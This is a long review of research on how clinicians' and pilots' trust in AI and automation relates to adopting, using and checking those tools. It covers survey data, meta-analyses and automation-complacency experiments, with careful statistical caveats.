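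Doctors most often reported using AI to summarize medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%). Only 17% reported using it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. But some of the other uses also influence decisions. If our doctor asks an AI assistant how to dose enoxaparin in kidney failure, its summary of the guidelines could lead to the same overdose as the dosing software. The share of doctors who use AI for decision support, meaning to inform what they do for a patient, is therefore probably between 17% and 72%.

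The AMA also asked physicians what would help them adopt AI tools. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body was important to 88% of them, and assurances about data privacy to 86%. Fewer than half gave the same importance to recommendations from the leaders of their practice or specialty, or to use by other physicians they knew. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.66 between social influence and intention. Doctors may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them, the correlation may be inflated, or American doctors may differ from the mostly Asian samples that Dingel and colleagues pooled.

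### Using a tool without trusting it much

Clinicians can adopt AI without trusting it much. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians between February and April 2025, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. With so few people surveyed, the share among similar clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 60%. The researchers could not calculate a response rate because they recruited partly through flyers and word of mouth.

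It would be wrong to subtract this 47% from the AMA's 72% and conclude that a quarter of doctors use AI they think is unreliable. The two surveys asked different people different questions about a year apart, and many of the Emory respondents were nurses or other clinicians who are not physicians. But the Emory answers show the same mixture within one group. Of the 57 clinicians, 22 had used AI in their clinical work, 16 of them daily or weekly. Twelve of the 22 named lack of trust in AI recommendations as a barrier to adoption. At least six people must therefore have used AI every week or more often and also named lack of trust as a barrier. (Some may have been thinking of their colleagues' distrust rather than their own.)

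Greater use of AI was not clearly linked to greater trust across the departments either. Ten of the 13 emergency clinicians had used AI, compared with 12 of the 39 intensive care clinicians, but the two groups' trust in it did not differ significantly. The study was too small to rule out a real difference.

A clinician may use a tool she doubts for several ordinary reasons. It may save time on work she will read through anyway, such as a draft discharge letter. Its answers may be quick to check, or her employer may have built it into the record system. One nurse told Darla and colleagues, "I only trust AI 50%", and explained that she still worked through the reasoning herself. Partial trust like hers may be better than high trust, depending on whether she has time to do the same at the end of a night shift.

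Trust also depended on the patient. Of the clinicians surveyed, 75% would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 47% would for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. A hospital that surveyed its staff only about AI in general would miss this difference, and could conclude that they were ready for a tool that many of them would not trust with their sickest patients.

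The interviews complicate this pattern. Darla and colleagues took five clinicians through a case of septic shock, a life-threatening fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The clinicians were sceptical about using AI for the first, routine steps but more open to it for harder decisions later, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure, often on condition that they trusted the underlying data. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their answers make sense. A clinician gains little from advice on a step that the protocol already settles. She may want help most when she is least sure of the answer, which is also when she is least able to tell whether the tool is right. In UTAUT's terms, her performance expectancy, or how much she expects the tool to help her do her job, may rise in the same cases where her trust falls.

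These answers were about mock alerts and hypothetical patients, so they don't show what the clinicians would do with a working tool. Several of the researchers were also involved in a clinical trial of one such tool, and they acknowledge that this might have led them to present these systems too favourably.

### Why adoption is different in airlines

Doctors have some say in which tools they use, and want more. In the AMA survey, 85% wanted to be consulted about or responsible for adopting AI in their practice. Doctors can also use a chatbot on their own phones, regardless of which tools their hospital has bought.

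An airline pilot has to fly with equipment that a manufacturer designed, a regulator certified and her airline bought. She mainly chooses how much of the automation to use at a given moment. When flying to an airport, for example, she can let the autopilot follow the route in the flight management system, set the headings and altitudes for the autopilot herself, or fly by hand.

Asking a pilot whether she intends to use a new warning system is of little value if it will be in her aircraft anyway. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) classes this as compulsory use and predicts that social influence will matter more there, because managers can reward or punish. It is reasonable to ask whether she would use a particular level of automation, such as keeping the autopilot on during a visual approach. Otherwise, surveys of pilots are more useful as evidence of what they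 would accept, which airlines and regulators may consider before deciding whether to adopt a system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aviation safety in Europe. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes draft guidance on "AI trustworthiness" for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Trustworthiness here is a property of the system that a manufacturer has to demonstrate, and pilots may trust a system more or less than that property warrants.

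EASA has also surveyed aviation staff. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 people, who rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each of eight hypothetical uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages across all eight were 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust, all slightly above the midpoint of 4.

In one case, respondents had to say whether they would let an AI system take over and start a go-around by itself, abandoning the landing and climbing away. The three ratings averaged 4.46, with acceptance the lowest at 4.27. Respondents were more wary of an AI system that monitors a pilot's physiological data to judge workload, for which trust averaged only 3.86. Their objections were mostly about privacy and threats to the pilot's career. The highest-rated case, at 4.88, was a system that assigns airlines to airport terminals, which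 has no direct bearing on safety. As at Emory, people seem more willing to accept AI when a mistake would not endanger anyone.

Two-thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases. This figure alone does not show how unpopular any one use was, because each person had eight chances to object. If 13% had rejected each case, independently of their other answers, two-thirds would have rejected at least one. The real rejection rates were probably higher than 13%, since people who dislike one use of AI tend to dislike others.

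Respondents were much more definite about regulation. The survey asked about it in six of the eight cases, and the shares in favour ranged from 80.5% for the allocation of terminals to 98.3% for teaming with AI, according to slides published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Like the doctors who wanted a trusted body to validate their tools, many people in aviation seem to want someone other than the user to establish that a system is safe.

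These results do not represent airline pilots in general. The respondents came from many technical areas of aviation, 17% worked for national authorities, and all of them had some link to AI. Berlenga also had respondents rate comfort, trust and acceptance on the same form and scale, so the shared-method problem applies here too. The answers are also fairly old, since the survey closed in January 2024 and EASA (2025) did not release the results until September 2025.

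Pilots' organisations have set conditions for accepting AI. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations argue that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that humans must keep full control. They also call for pilots' trust in AI to be calibrated, not simply increased.

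Some of these conditions have little to do with whether the technology works. *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026), a global study of the profession, describes AI as an existential threat to pilots. A pilot may well reject a system she believes is accurate if she expects her airline to use it to justify employing fewer crew. The position paper also raises the use of pilots' data. Airlines routinely record flight data to find safety problems, and IFALPA points out that pilots consent to this on the understanding that the data will stay confidential and be used only for safety. If an airline used the same data to train an AI system, pilots could object to the system however well it performed. A low acceptance score might then reflect distrust of the airline, which better software would not change.

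## Whether trust scores predict use and checking

Clinicians who trust a tool more usually intend to use it more. The correlation between trust and intention was 0.73 in the studies that Dingel and colleagues pooled. But when researchers observed what people did with automation, those who reported more trust used it only slightly more than others did. The evidence on whether they check it less is limited and mixed.

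### Trust and use

The fullest summary of this evidence began as part of Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Patton searched for published studies that measured trust by questionnaire and observed whether people depended on the automation. She counted people as depending on it if they switched it on or acted in line with its output, and she excluded studies that reported only how accurate people were.

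She found 25 correlations in ten papers. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence (0.15 squared). The abstract of the version that Patton and Wickens published a year later does not give the average.

Suppose a hospital ranks its doctors by their trust in the dosing software and picks out the top half. If trust had nothing to do with use, 50% of these doctors would also be in the top half for using the software. With a correlation of 0.15, about 55% would be. With a correlation of 0.73, it would be about 76%. (These figures assume that both trust and use follow a bell curve.)

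The dissertation lists every correlation, so anyone can recalculate the average:

| Which of Patton's correlations | Average |
|---|---|
| All 25, counted equally | 0.15 |
| All 25, weighted by number of people | 0.165 |
| Without two from groups of six people | 0.13 |
| One average for each of the ten papers | 0.23 |
| Compliance only (10 correlations) | 0.13 |
| Reliance only (9 correlations) | 0.21 |
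| Switching the automation on (6 correlations) | 0.07 |

All of these are small, but they rest on fewer than 25 independent results. Five of the correlations come from one paper by Chien and colleagues. Two of those came from the same 360 people and three from groups of 120, who may well be the same 360 people divided into three. That paper carries half the weight in the weighted average. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from only six people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97.

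Patton also notes that one paper gave the size of a significant correlation between trust and reliance but not of a non-significant one between trust and compliance. If other researchers also left out their weak results, the true average is lower than 0.15. The correlations for compliance and reliance in the table differ too little, and come from too few papers, to show that trust matters more for one than the other.

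*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a similar result from an experiment with dermatologists. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave to an AI tool's advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Dermatologists who trusted the tool more accepted its advice more often when it was right and they had been wrong, but less often kept their own correct answer when the tool was wrong. The paper states that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation in these two tendencies, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%.

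*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust ratings and behaviour generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the relationship varies widely. It cites research that found a stronger link for more complex autonomous systems and in unfamiliar situations. Trust may therefore matter more in a doctor's first weeks with a new tool, before she has formed a habit of using or ignoring it.

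### Trust and checking

A doctor can use a tool for every order and also check every order, so a correlation between trust and use doesn't show whether doctors check. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring separately. People who reported more trust looked at the automation less, with an average correlation of −0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in monitoring. She suggested that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

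This average comes from only three correlations in two studies. Two, −0.25 and −0.27, came from the same 35 people, and the third, −0.41, came from six. With 35 people, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.55 to slightly above zero could have produced the first two.

A fourth correlation was positive (0.35). In a study by Pak and colleagues, 45 people could open extra information before accepting or rejecting a tool's suggestion, and those who trusted the tool more opened the information more often. Patton's average over all four correlations was −0.14, but she preferred the average without this study because opening and digesting information takes more effort than a glance.

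That is a fair reason to separate the two behaviours, but the checking in Pak's study is closer to the kind that keeps patients safe. The doctor in our example would catch the double dose by opening this morning's blood test, not by glancing at the dosing screen. One study of 45 people can't establish that trusting users check more. People might instead have trusted the tool more because they opened the information and found that it supported the tool. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a high trust score means little checking.

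Whether trust predicts checking also seems to depend on the type of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored a system with an automated aid. Trust was scored separately for the three bases that Lee and See described, which are performance, process and purpose. People with more performance-based trust looked at the monitoring task less often, but process-based and purpose-based trust had no clear relation to looking. This is plausible because a doctor who has seen the software get hundreds of doses right has an obvious reason to look less, while a doctor who understands how it works may look less for most patients and more for those with failing kidneys. A hospital that added all three kinds of trust into one score would make the link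 harder to see.

People may also look at automation less because they are busy, whether or not they trust it. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which participants looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in the automation fell. In another experiment, by Zhang and Yang, participants also looked less under a heavier workload, while their trust stayed the same. Presumably they had less time to look. A researcher who inferred trust from eye movements would have wrongly concluded that Karpinsky's participants trusted the automation more as their workload rose.

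People can also look at automation without verifying its output. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a paper on automated help with decisions, cites work by Merritt and colleagues for the point that trust may not predict whether people detect the automation's failures. Detecting failures is usually the outcome a hospital or airline cares about.

Distrust does lead some people to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which people judged factual claims with help from an AI system, one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But that participant had the evidence available and time to read it. A doctor who distrusts the enoxaparin dose may still sign the order if the blood test is two screens away and her phone is ringing.

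### Whether complacency scores do better

The evidence that the complacency scale predicts checking better than a general trust score is poor, even though Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman designed it with monitoring in mind. In the experiment that Lee and See described, high scorers caught more failures than low scorers when reliability stayed constant, the reverse of what the scale should have predicted.

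One possible reason is that the scale largely measures a person's propensity to trust machines, which has not predicted behaviour well either. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on how people respond to AI advice, cites two earlier studies in which this propensity did not predict whether people relied on an AI assistant.

The revised monitoring scale correlated at −0.38 with how closely people said they would watch, which could be quite different from how closely they actually watch. If, for example, stated intentions correlated at 0.30 with actual watching, and the scale were related to actual watching only through those intentions, the scale and actual watching would correlate at −0.11. An airline that used either version of the scale to decide which pilots need extra training in monitoring would probably pick many of the wrong people.

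### The US Army study

The Army study by Ranes and colleagues measured propensity, trust and behaviour in the same 17 professional pilots, who had an average of about 2,190 flight hours. Each pilot completed four simulated trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring a system at the same time.

Automation was available for every job. An aviator could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers call delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when performance on a job dropped too low, which they call compliance. They use "reliance" for the total time the automation was on. This differs from Meyer's sense of the word, because an aviator could leave the automation on for a whole trial while watching it suspiciously.

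Neither the aviators' propensity scores nor their scores on the Jian checklist predicted any of the three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Propensity to trust | Trust after each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Switching automation on unprompted | p = 0.74 | p = 0.99 |
| Accepting a prompt | p = 0.72 | p = 0.39 |
| Time with automation on | p above 0.48 | p above 0.48 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if there were none, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 to call a link significant. The report's abstract incorrectly gives all the p-values for use as above 0.48. The p-value for prompts was 0.39, although that is not close to significant either.

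Aviators delegated some jobs much more often than others. Across four trials, the 17 aviators had 68 chances to delegate each job. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Resource management and tracking need constant small adjustments, so handing them over probably saves more effort.

Workload predicted whether aviators accepted a prompt offering automated help, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't. The prompts appeared when an aviator was doing badly at a task, so this may show that people accept help when they are struggling, whatever they think of the automation. Accepting usually helped, with task scores about one point higher for every additional 10 percentage points of time the automation was on.

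Seventeen people are far too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, a study of 17 people would detect it less than one time in ten, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 350 people. The repeated trials show more about how each aviator's trust changed, but the sample is still only 17 aviators. The study is good evidence that trust doesn't correlate with use as strongly as it does with intention, but it is consistent with a weak correlation between trust and use.

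Aviators also filled in the Jian checklist after they had used the automation, so their experience in the trial could have changed their trust. The study didn't measure checking either. Ranes and colleagues recorded eye movements but left them out of the analysis. They suggest that aviators kept monitoring the automation, because those who used it more did not report a lower workload. That may be right, but the work of operating the automation could also explain why their workload ratings weren't lower.

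### Why trust predicts use so weakly

A trust score can fail to predict use because people deciding whether to use a tool compare it with themselves. Lee and Moray proposed in the early 1990s that use depends on trust minus self-confidence, meaning a person's confidence that she can do the task by hand. Suppose a doctor rates her trust in dosing software at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own calculations at 9. The difference is −2, so she works out the dose herself. A newly qualified colleague rates the software at 5 and himself at 3. His difference is +2, so he uses the software, although he trusts it less than she does.

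Patton reports in her review that Lee and Moray, Riley, and de Vries and colleagues all found that people used automation less when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. Trust alone predicted use poorly in Lee and Moray's 1992 study, for which she gives three correlations between trust and use, all around −0.2.

Patton tested the idea with about 150 students in a simulated warehouse. They had to match package barcodes while sending off each truck within three seconds of its filling up. An automated alert could tell them when a truck was full. It was right for 13 of 15 trucks. At two points, the students chose whether to have it on.

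Students who never switched the alert on trusted it less than the rest, but those who used it once and those who used it twice trusted it about equally. Self-confidence was highest among students who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it twice. The gap between self-confidence and trust also shrank as use increased. This gap was again related to use in two later experiments with a task about detecting hostile ships.

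The students' performance did not justify their self-confidence. They rated their confidence at about 6.4 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for trust in the alert, but sent off only about 60% of the trucks in time. When Patton made the barcodes harder to tell apart, they did worse at both tasks but were about as confident as before. People who overestimate their own skill may reject a tool that would help them, even if they judge the tool accurately. However, the students gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify the choice.

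The difference between people's trust and self-confidence scores doesn't perfectly predict their use of automation either. In a study by Wiczorek and Meyer, people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust still didn't do everything by hand.

Self-confidence matters less when people cannot realistically do the task themselves. A doctor with eight patients waiting may depend on software she distrusts because she doesn't have the hour it would take to look up every dose. Hoff and Bashir suggested that trust and dependence are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide, or can't tell how much the automation is helping them. If a hospital requires doctors to use the software for every order, they all use it equally, so trust can't be correlated with use. Clinicians can also accept a tool's wrong advice even when they report less trust in it.

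Higher workload does not always increase dependence. Patton found few experiments that examined workload, trust and dependence together. In one, Chien and colleagues found that people complied with the automation more under a heavier workload but relied on it most under a lighter one. Zhang and Yang found that workload had no effect on reliance. Researchers who measure only trust and use can easily mistake the effects of workload, in either direction, for noise.

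#### Narrow ranges and noisy measures

The remaining reasons are statistical. Correlations shrink when the people in a study are too similar. If the correlation in a varied population is r, and a study's participants have only a fraction k of the usual spread in trust, the study will find about

r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

For example, suppose trust and use correlate at 0.50 among all doctors, but a hospital surveys only the volunteers for a pilot scheme, whose trust scores vary half as much. The correlation among the volunteers would be about 0.28. Behaviour can have a narrow range too. If every doctor in a trial accepts between 90% and 95% of the software's suggestions, there is little variation for trust to explain.

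Measurement error weakens correlations in a similar way. The formula that Dingel and colleagues' correction reverses is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

where both reliabilities run from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Trust questionnaires usually do well here, with an alpha of about 0.90. Behaviour is often the noisier measure. If a researcher watches a doctor sign four orders, whether she checks them depends a good deal on how busy she was and what the patients had, so the count is a poor guide to her habits.

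The formula for Cronbach's alpha shows how much the number of orders observed matters if one treats each order as a question in a test. Suppose that whether a doctor checks one order correlates at 0.10 with whether she checks another. Reliability is then 0.31 with four orders and 0.82 with forty. If the true correlation between trust and checking were −0.40, a researcher would find about −0.21 with four orders and −0.34 with forty. Many experiments include only a few automation failures, and some include just one, so they may substantially underestimate how much trust affects what people do when a tool is wrong.

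Even so, noise probably does not account for most of the gap between intention and behaviour. If trust scores have a reliability of 0.90 and measures of behaviour only 0.40, correcting for noise raises Patton's average correlation from 0.15 to 0.25, which is still only about 6% of the variation. Raising it to 0.73, the correlation with intention, would require behaviour measures with a reliability of about 0.05, which is almost pure noise. Some of the gap must come from the causes described above, and some from the overlapping questions that inflate the correlation with intention.

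### When a tool becomes more reliable

Many people find a weak correlation between trust and use hard to believe, because they have seen users lose faith in a bad tool and stop using it. Experiments support that observation, and Patton's review of studies that varied how reliable the automation was found that trust and dependence generally rose and fell with reliability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, people gave the more reliable automation an average trust rating of 3.14 and the less reliable version 2.30, a large difference compared with the spread of ratings among people who used the same version.

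This is compatible with a correlation near zero across people. Suppose four doctors use dosing software that is right 70% of the time, and the hospital then improves it to 90%:

| Doctor | Trust at 70% (out of 7) | Orders using it | Trust at 90% (out of 7) | Orders using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60% | 4 | 70% |
| B | 4 | 40% | 5 | 50% |
| C | 5 | 70% | 6 | 80% |
| D | 6 | 50% | 7 | 60% |
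| **Average** | **4.5** | **55%** | **5.5** | **65%** |

All four doctors trust the software more and use it more after it is improved. But the correlation between trust and use across the doctors is zero both before and after. Doctor D trusts the software most but uses it less than doctor A, who trusts it least. Perhaps D has more confidence in her own arithmetic or sees simpler cases. The hospital can reasonably expect a better tool to raise both trust and use, but it can't tell from the trust scores which doctors use the tool most.

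Patton cites three studies, including two by Chancey and colleagues, that found reliability changes dependence partly by changing trust. In the example, this would mean each doctor uses the software more because her own trust has gone up by a point. That can be true even though differences between the doctors depend on other things.

Trust ratings may change more than behaviour does. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. A hospital that sees a big jump in trust after improving its software should therefore expect a smaller change in use. Sometimes use hardly changes. The Army aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that both may have seemed good enough to people with four jobs to do. This is worrying for safety because the less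 reliable version failed three times as often.

Combining different versions of a tool in one analysis can also create a misleading correlation. In the example, pooling all eight pairs of figures gives a correlation of 0.17 between trust and use, although there was none among doctors using the same version. Something similar may have happened in *Show me the evidence*. Across all participants, trust correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425, much higher than Patton's average. But within the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlations were all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Large differences between the groups could produce this reversal, but until someone explains it, 0.425 is not good evidence that trusting people follow AI advice more.

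It is also somewhat unclear what that questionnaire measured. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. It describes the questionnaire as a "trust and belief intention scale", so some questions may have asked what people intended to do. As with the surveys of intention, such questions would tend to raise the overall correlation.

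Trust and behaviour can also recover from errors at different speeds. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI system that made mistakes for a period and then improved. Afterwards, they and the AI together performed as well as they had before the mistakes, and participants reported relying on the system as much as they had at the start, but their trust did not recover in the same way. A hospital that surveyed its doctors shortly after fixing a fault in its dosing software might find that they still distrusted the software, though most of them had gone back to using it as before.

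## Why checking declines when a tool is usually right

Trust scores poorly predict which people will check a tool. Researchers have learned more by changing the tool and counting how many of its failures people catch. In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. They caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes. This difference appeared only when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

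### The flight simulation

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges for faults in temperature and pressure.

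The pointer on one of the gauges drifted away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually the automation detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault went away by itself.

| Condition | Faults the automation caught | Faults left to the person |
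|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 every ten minutes |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 every ten minutes |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9, alternating every ten minutes | 2 and 7, alternating |

The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the target and the fuel but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that people had to catch whatever it missed.

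In practice sessions without automation, both groups had caught most of the faults. In the first ten minutes with automation, the difference between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups could have been due to chance. From then on, the variable group did significantly better. After about 40 minutes, it was catching more than 80% of the automation's failures, while the constant group's rate stayed low.

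For the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

The gap widened mainly because the variable group improved. The constant group's checking dropped when the automation took over the gauges, rather than declining gradually, and it did not recover.

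### Does the tool have to be right most of the time?

People whose automation missed seven of 16 faults were no better at catching its failures than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constant reliability to matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first use it, and that encountering it again in the same way strengthens the idea. Automation whose reliability kept changing would prevent this.

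The simulator's design suggests another possible reason. People got no feedback when they missed a failure, so someone who caught only two of the seven failures in a ten-minute period might think there had been only two, which would make the bad automation seem about as reliable as the good automation really was.

However, each constant-reliability condition probably had only six people, too few to show that the level of reliability makes no difference. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the job by hand. The results differ on how much reliability matters, but in both experiments, people watched less well when they had automation.

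Poor monitoring can cancel out the benefit of a better tool. Suppose one tool catches 87.5% of faults and its supervisor catches 30% of the rest. Another tool catches only 56.25%, but its supervisor catches 80% of the rest. Both pairs catch about 91% of all faults. If both tools fail completely, the first pair will do much worse because its supervisor catches only 30% of what the tool misses.

### Why the effect needs competing tasks

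People in the 1993 experiments caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. When they had three tasks, every look at the gauges took time from the target and the fuel, which both needed constant correction.

Automation is useful partly because it lets people look away from the task it handles. In a second experiment in the 1992 report, people kept the target centred more accurately when the computer took over one of the other two tasks, but they did not supervise the automated tasks closely. When the researchers asked afterwards about small irregularities in the automation, people reported noticing 50% of those in tracking, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management. These figures are rough, because people had to remember the irregularities until they finished a block, and each figure came from only six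 people.

Hospitals should be careful about using a quiet room to test whether doctors check a tool's advice. Our doctor would probably open this morning's blood test if the enoxaparin order were her only task, but that would not show what she does with eight patients waiting and a phone ringing.

Having only one task doesn't guarantee good checking either. The simulator sessions lasted 30 minutes, and something went wrong with a gauge about every 40 seconds. In a driving simulator, people watching for hazards in a partially automated car detected fewer as the 40-minute drive went on. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on research in psychology and neuroscience, argues that nobody can maintain perfect vigilance. When a check is difficult, as in the diagnostic tasks that Lyell and Coiera reviewed, the effort may discourage people from checking even if nothing else needs their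 attention.

### Students, experts and later tests

Later studies also found that people often monitor reliable automation badly, but findings differ on who is most at risk. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes a study in which 40 students did the same three tasks in two 40-minute sessions, a day apart. Students who scored high on the complacency scale monitored the automation worse, but Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that high scorers caught more failures when reliability was constant.

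In the later study, complacency scores also correlated with scores on questionnaires about how easily people get bored (0.60) and everyday mental slips (0.71). The scale may therefore have picked out students who find it hard to pay attention to anything for long. This would also explain why high scorers did worse at tracking the target by hand.

Experience does not seem to prevent complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This fits the original experiments, in which the constant group improved little over two hours of practice while the automation was working.

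Long experience may even make checking less likely. Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, argued in 1981 that experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, although one would expect them to prevent accidents. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, mentions an Airbus A320 pilot who miscalculated his take-off performance at his home base and later commented on complacency. Experts have seen a procedure work many more times than novices have, but they also know better what a wrong answer looks like, so they should catch more errors when they do check. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the error looks odd at a glance, and a standard dose of enoxaparin looks normal even when it is wrong for the patient.

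Knowing why a tool fails may help more than practice. Experiments by Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that people are more likely to become complacent when they aren't told how an automated aid behaves. A doctor who knows that the software sometimes uses old blood tests can look for that fault, but one who has only heard that it is "not completely reliable" won't know where to look.

### How attention moves away from a reliable tool

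Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias mainly by how people divide their attention among competing tasks. Our doctor has a ward to run, and checking one patient's blood test leaves her less time for other patients. When the software is new, she opens the blood test for most orders anyway. The software is right again and again, so most of these checks take time and change nothing.

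When dosing software is usually right, a clinician gradually spends less time checking it and more on work where her time makes more difference. She checks the blood test for one order in five, and later only if a dose looks odd. Then the software uses an old test for a patient whose kidneys have since failed. The dose looks normal, so she signs the order without checking the test.

A clinician or pilot can start checking less without deciding that checking is unnecessary or having a strong opinion about the software. This may be one reason answers to trust questionnaires are only loosely related to how much people monitor it.

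Software seems more accurate when a clinician checks it less, because she finds fewer of its errors. Suppose it gets 2% of doses wrong and she catches 80% of the errors in the orders she checks. If she checks all of 1,000 orders, she will find about 16 errors. If she checks only one in five, she will find about three and could easily conclude that the software has improved.

People also draw this kind of false reassurance from risks that involve no automation. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, England, where a team of railway workers had walked back along a line open to trains without incident, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

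#### Looking without taking it in

The doctor may also open the blood test and still miss the problem. Researchers who record eye movements can tell that she looked at the result, but not whether she read the date beside it. People take in only part of what is in front of them at each glance, and they miss even what they attend to if they give it too little time. They are especially likely to miss something they are not looking for. In one experiment, radiologists searching lung scans for signs of disease missed a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

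Someone who expects the software to be right may look at the kidney result to confirm that it is there, see a plausible number and move on. Counting how often people look will therefore overestimate how well they check.

#### A difficulty for the account

In the 1992 experiment, the constant group missed many more failures than the variable group but performed about equally well at tracking and fuel management. If neglecting the automation had saved attention, one would expect the constant group to have done better at those tasks. In the study that MITRE describes, the students with high complacency scores did worse at both monitoring and tracking.

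Perhaps the manual tasks could not benefit from the extra attention, or the performance measures were too crude to show a small improvement. Some people may also have paid less attention to everything. The finding that people catch failures well when they have only one task still strongly supports the attentional account, but it doesn't show where the missing attention goes.

### Does missing a failure prove complacency?

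Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Nobody can look at every instrument all the time, so even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than she should have. Aerossurance quotes their complaint that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

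In the flight simulator, a fault that the automation missed stayed visible on the gauges for ten seconds. Suppose that, given everything else a person had to do, the best plan was to look at each gauge once every 20 seconds. Half of these faults would appear and disappear between looks, so even an operator who followed this plan perfectly would miss them. A researcher who counted only the misses would call her complacent.

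Some definitions of complacency ignore this problem. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, in a later experiment with 120 non-pilots, define it as an "inability to detect an automation malfunction". Under that definition, our perfect operator is complacent half the time. An early manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents had a better definition, which required an "unjustified assumption" that the system was in a satisfactory state, although someone still has to work out which assumptions are justified.

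Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a mathematical model of a similar flight simulation that assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. They then used it to judge how people had behaved in an earlier experiment. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that was further from the best strategy than the others did, which supports the original finding to some extent.

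But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this does not fit complacency, which should get worse as people get used to the automation. Their model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, although one would expect a tool that fails more often to need more attention. Assigning penalties differently in the model might change this result.

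The 1992 results partly answer Moray and Inagaki. The variable group caught over 80% of failures without doing noticeably worse at the other tasks, so the constant group could probably have watched the gauges more closely without much harm to their other work. But the researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the other tasks and, as far as the report shows, set no penalty for missing a fault, so a person who took the instruction seriously might reasonably have neglected the gauges.

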